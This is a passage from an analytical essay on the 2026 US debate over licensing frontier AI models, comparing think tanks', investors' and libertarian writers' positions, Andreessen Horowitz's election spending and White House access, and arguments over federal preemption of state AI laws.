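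| Licensing is prior restraint | Nobody should need permission to speak | Model weights or outputs count as speech |
| Officials will abuse the power | Officials use discretion to reward and punish | Few companies make frontier models, so officials can easily pressure them all |

The premises in the middle column are reasons to expect some harm from licensing in any industry. They justify a conclusion about AI on their own only for someone who thinks no license is ever worth that harm. Everyone else needs the claims in the right-hand column, and the events of 2026 support some of these and weaken others. Mythos is evidence against the claim that models add little to what attackers can already do, while the low training compute totals of most Claude models support the claim that compute predicts danger poorly.

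The table can't show which premises persuade a given opponent. A think tank may publish an argument about the quality of tests because it expects readers to find that more convincing than a general case against the state. Opponents' statements about other technologies are better evidence of what persuades them.

### Drugs, nuclear power and cryptocurrency

Cato's scholars oppose permits well outside AI. In 2020 Jeffrey Singer and Michael Cannon argued in a Cato paper that the government should no longer have the power to require prescriptions for medicines. Cato's financial scholars want to cut back the rules that make banks and cryptocurrency exchanges report on their customers. The institute has also opposed government help that an industry wanted. In 1984 it published a paper by Barry Brownstein criticizing the law that limits nuclear operators' liability for accidents. By the same reasoning,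 an AI developer should need no license and should get no special protection from lawsuits by people it harms.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute is just as consistent, and its longtime general counsel, Sam Kazman, was writing about the FDA's "deadly overcaution" in 1990. Some libertarians say openly that they are suspicious before they consider the details of AI. The journalist Rikki Schlott, in an item that Cato published as *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* (Schlott, 2026), called herself "pretty libertarian" and said she is suspicious when everyone suddenly becomes passionate about an issue, which is a reason to distrust any popular cause, including a justified one.

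R Street is more selective. It has supported a carbon tax, and its energy scholars have asked for faster licensing of nuclear reactors rather than an end to it.

Andreessen Horowitz makes similar complaints about regulators in several industries, but it doesn't oppose every permit. In their 2024 agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz called bad government policies the "#1 threat" to startups and accused regulators of hobbling blockchain companies before turning to AI. In a June 2026 conversation, *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), Andreessen again listed regulation among the main barriers to progress. But the firm invests in biotechnology companies that need FDA approval, and it supported the GENIUS Act of 2025. That law requires companies to get a regulator's approval before issuing stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. In exchange,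 it gave stablecoin issuers, which had operated in a legal gray area, a secure place in the financial system.

A firm that opposed permits on principle would have had trouble supporting that law. The firm may still have a coherent reason to treat AI differently. For example, regulators have long experience with companies that hold other people's money but very little with frontier models. That reason belongs in the right-hand column of the table, so the firm has to defend it with evidence about AI.

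The comparison shows that a general view of the state is enough to explain the position of Cato and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Their arguments about AI may still be sincere and correct, since a sound objection to permits might apply in every industry. But the comparison limits how much anyone can learn from their verdict. If an organization opposes 95 percent of harmful licensing laws and 90 percent of beneficial ones, its opposition to a new law is almost no evidence that the law is harmful, because it would probably have opposed the law either way. Its support would be stronger evidence that the law is beneficial, since it supports 10 percent of the beneficial laws and only 5 percent of the harmful ones.

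### Libertarians who want rules for AI

People who usually oppose regulation but make an exception for AI are therefore worth hearing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is one. During the COVID-19 pandemic he repeatedly wrote "FDA delenda est" ("the FDA must be destroyed"). He also founded Balsa Research, a nonprofit that campaigns to repeal the Jones Act, a 1920 law that keeps foreign-built ships from carrying goods between American ports.

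Mowshowitz nevertheless supported California's SB 1047, and in October 2026 he attacked Anthropic's draft bill for making dangerous models too hard to stop. Anthropic had compared its proposed court procedure to existing procedures for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants a formal procedure that lets officials take a model down before arguing the case and lets the company quickly challenge the decision in court. He says he takes the potential for abuse seriously, "especially abuse of threats", but thinks the Fable episode showed that the government already has this power and uses it badly.

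Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a 2007 essay, *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, that there were excellent arguments for letting shops sell products the government had banned, though he insisted that some customers would die. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he partly blamed the FDA for keeping a safer intravenous formula from American infants who couldn't eat normally. But in *Time* in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He expects that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

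Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares many of Andreessen's premises. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he wrote that delaying technology usually does great harm, and he warned against concentrated power in both governments and companies. But he thought AI was different enough from other technologies to need special care. In a January 2025 sequel he proposed starting with legal liability, particularly for users. If that proved too weak, he would consider a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running.

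Under Buterin's design, the same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers couldn't switch off one company's chips and spare another's. That would remove much of the opportunity for favoritism that libertarians fear in a licensing agency, but it would also prevent anyone from using the power against a single dangerous model.

Dean Ball accepts the least regulation of the four. He worked at the Mercatus Center, and in February 2024 he attacked SB 1047 in an essay, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. That October, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about AI, called in *Time* for disclosure of new capabilities and safety arguments, and for whistleblower protections. Ball later proposed private auditors and rules based on research spending. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that under the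 Trump administration's informal controls, nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

Distrust of the state clearly influences the rules these four propose. Mowshowitz wants quick appeals, Yudkowsky would give governments no exemption, Buterin would prevent selective enforcement, and Ball would make certifiers compete. But this distrust doesn't determine how strict the rules are. Yudkowsky wants a ban and Ball wants disclosure and audits, mainly because Yudkowsky expects AI to cause extinction and Ball sees a smaller danger.

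Four writers are too few to show how common this combination of views is, and they are well known partly because it is unusual. Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky also belong to the same intellectual community, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent conclusions would be. The comparison does show that someone can distrust regulators and still accept special rules for AI.

### Opponents who accept regulation elsewhere

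Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose AI licensing but support a substantial role for regulators. In June 2023, within weeks of Altman's call for a licensing agency, they published an essay titled *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) defends that role for regulators and criticizes companies that sell unreliable software for predicting crime or job performance.

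Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on facts about AI. They argued that the cost of training a capable model keeps falling, so a license that binds large companies would not stop determined outsiders for long. They also worried that many products would come to depend on a few approved models and share the same flaws. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they proposed making society more resilient instead, with stronger defenses and better reporting of what goes wrong. Kapoor was also a lead author of a 2024 paper that proposed a method for assessing the marginal risk of open models. Casado uses the same concept, and its appeal therefore can't come entirely from investors' interests.

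Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, is another opponent who accepts government compulsion in other areas. In 2020 he led Masks4All, a campaign asking American governors to require masks in public. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) he argued that licensing would give a few companies and governments full access to the most powerful models while everyone else got restricted versions. He considered this imbalance more dangerous than wide access, and he preferred to regulate what people do with models.

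Howard shares the libertarians' fear of concentrated power, although he applies it to large companies as much as to the state. He also has a professional interest in open models, since his company Answer.AI builds on them. Narayanan and Kapoor are a clearer example of people who reject licensing without thinking that regulators generally do more harm than good. They might still be wrong about AI, since their argument for resilience is weaker if a model can cause a disaster before defenders have time to respond. Mowshowitz and Cato disagree about whether that could happen.

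### Investments and election spending

Licensing could affect Andreessen Horowitz's investments in different ways. The firm has invested in OpenAI and in younger developers such as Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, as well as many startups that build products on other companies' models. If licensing protects established developers, it would help the firm's stake in OpenAI and hurt most of its other AI investments. Marc Andreessen also sits on the board of Meta, which is too large to fit the term "Little Tech".

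The firm's founders are among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network started with $100 million to support friendly politicians of both parties and oppose those it thought would hold AI back. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes this as a copy of the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy. According to Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, the firm also funds Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network.

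Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to campaign filings (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). All of the $25 million the group raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from the two men and their firm (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also major donors. An affiliated group, Build American AI, campaigns against stricter regulation and doesn't have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed's tracking site.

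Commercial interest could explain donations this large even if regulation had only a small effect on the firm's investments. Venture capitalists commonly keep about a fifth of their funds' profits. If a firm had, for example, $15 billion in AI holdings and lighter regulation raised their value by 1.7 percent, the gain would be about $250 million and the partners' share about $50 million, which is what the two founders gave. This doesn't prove that commercial interest was their motive.

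Public First, which wants stronger safeguards than Leading the Future does, also received industry money. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. The Public First and Leading the Future networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries.

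Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election, when it spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Super PACs linked to it put $4.8 million into their largest competitive race, the Senate election in South Carolina, and their candidate lost. Crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Most of the money they spent on those races came from crypto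 groups. The losses show that money could not reliably elect the industry's allies, but they aren't evidence that voters had considered and rejected the case against licensing, because many were angry about data centers and jobs.

### Access to the White House

The firm had more success in Washington. In Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), current and former aides said that top White House officials regularly made their first outside call to the firm about decisions affecting tech companies' AI plans. The officials usually called its chief lobbyist, Collin McCune. AllMind AI's *Pressure from Silicon Valley helped block Trump’s expected order on AI* says that industry leaders and David Sacks talked Trump out of signing an expected order on vetting models, but it doesn't name the firm. Whatever influence the firm had, it didn't prevent the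 order of June 2 or the suspension of Fable ten days later.

Critics noticed that the founders had criticized President Biden much more loudly. His 2023 order used a Korean War-era law to make developers share safety test results, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) listed Andreessen among the Trump supporters who had attacked this scrutiny. In July 2024 he and Horowitz explained on a podcast why they were backing Trump. They praised his promise to repeal Biden's order and complained that Biden had never met them and that the head of the securities regulator had ignored at least half a dozen requests.

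Mike Masnick revisited the podcast in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* in June 2026. By then Trump's officials had forced one frontier model offline and restricted another, which went well beyond Biden's reporting rule. Masnick found no public sign that the founders regretted their choice and concluded that they had wanted access all along. As evidence, he cited an interview in which the investor Jason Calacanis, asked why investors had been so upset with Biden, said that Biden "didn't return their calls".

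Calacanis was explaining how business people think, so his remark isn't direct evidence about Andreessen or Horowitz. Their silence could also have other causes, such as having objected in private or fearing the kind of retaliation that libertarians warn about. Horowitz had said on the podcast that the government should regulate once things that need regulation start happening. He may have thought that a model able to write cyber weapons met that condition, though in that case he could have said so publicly.

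Others on the same side of the debate did speak up. The R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer as saying that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". Ball, who had worked in Trump's White House, was equally blunt. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that executives at frontier AI companies told Politico that Trump's improvised controls were more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. The think tanks applied their principle to a president many of their allies supported, while the firm's founders, as far as Masnick could tell, did not.

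Andreessen did publish a long satirical post about AI regulation that June. According to Coinlive, he set exaggerated arguments against regulation beside equally exaggerated ones for it. In the half favoring regulation, he pretended to look forward to a huge compliance industry, which a literal reader would mistake for a change of mind. Coinlive's account mentions no criticism of Trump or of the order against Anthropic, so the post does little to answer Masnick.

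a16z's general defense is that somebody has to represent companies too small to hire lobbyists. It has written that many advocacy groups say they protect the public while their work helps established companies, and that it built its political program so that new companies could compete. This is Yandle's bootleggers-and-Baptists argument again. The argument explains why startups might want an ally in Washington, but a16z profits if those startups succeed, so it is a poor judge of which of their interests the public shares.

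### What an interest can tell us

None of this refutes the firm's arguments. If a three-month review costs a startup a third of its cash, that is true whether an investor or a professor says it. Anthropic could also benefit from the audits it asks for, since a poorer rival might struggle to afford them, but that doesn't refute its arguments either.

A commercial interest matters more when readers can't check a claim themselves. Few people can verify that founders will leave the country if a bill passes, or that a portfolio company nearly closed because of legal costs, whereas anyone can check the arithmetic of a compute threshold. Claims that are hard to check need independent evidence. A commercial interest may also affect what a firm leaves out. Andreessen Horowitz accepts disclosure of a model's basic facts and asks for public investment in AI, but says much less about who should pay if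 a model causes a disaster too large for its developer to cover.

### Preemption as a test of consistency

Federal preemption would remove many of the state regulations that opponents of licensing dislike, but it would also leave decisions about AI to Washington, which they dislike too. A provision in a 2025 congressional bill would have imposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

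Someone who opposes regulation at any level of government should want Congress to override state AI laws and replace them with almost nothing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI plan clears the field* takes this position. It proposes a law saying that "for the most part, the federal government is prohibited from regulating AI", along with a ban on subsidies and a reduction in the government's own use of AI. This version of preemption gives no level of government more power, so the institute avoids the conflict between overriding the states and distrusting federal power.

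Cato comes closer to accepting central power. In October, Londoño wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork of state rules is costly and self-defeating. Three months earlier, he had accused the federal government of running a licensing system in disguise. The two positions are compatible if the statute also restrains federal officials, which had been his condition for supporting one. But a libertarian who feared the federal government more than California's would probably have put that restraint first.

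In Andreessen Horowitz's *Who Regulates AI?*, Matt Perault says that the firm supported the moratorium. He and his guests argue that Congress should govern how companies build models, while states should govern how people use them. Kevin Frazier compares this to cars, saying that a state may set its own speed limits but that chaos would follow if California redesigned every engine. However, federal law has let California set its own limits on car emissions since the late 1960s, and manufacturers have designed engines to meet them.

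Libertarians still have a principled case for federal preemption of state AI laws. Competition between states protects liberty when people can escape a bad law by moving. A developer can't easily escape a law that applies to any model sold in California, and it won't train a separate model for Texas. Licensing would make this problem severe. If ten states each independently had a 90 percent chance of deciding on time, all ten would be on time only about 35 percent of the time. Disclosure laws cause less difficulty, since a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

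The cost of a patchwork of state laws is partly an empirical question, and the firm has made a useful proposal for answering it. When a state law burdens other states, courts judge its constitutionality by whether the burden is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits, but they seldom have good figures for either. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) suggests that states publish estimates of both when they pass AI laws, and that a White House office analyze laws that federal officials consider too burdensome. The paper acknowledges that better evidence might save some state laws. However, an administration that already wants fewer state AI laws would choose which ones to analyze.

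Distrust of Washington can also lead people to support state regulation of AI. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, say they don't trust the federal government to build AI in the public interest. They also distrust large AI companies and regard the states as the only effective check on them. They point out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with local rules. Some people who prefer national rules don't want light ones. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress rather than the states must act decisively, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

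Support for preemption therefore doesn't reveal a motive by itself. An opponent's proposed replacement for the state laws is more informative. California, New York and Illinois require disclosure, and none of them has taken a frontier model off the market. Federal officials did that in June 2026 under existing laws. A statute that overrode the states without limiting those officials would remove the milder state rules while still letting the officials take models off the market.
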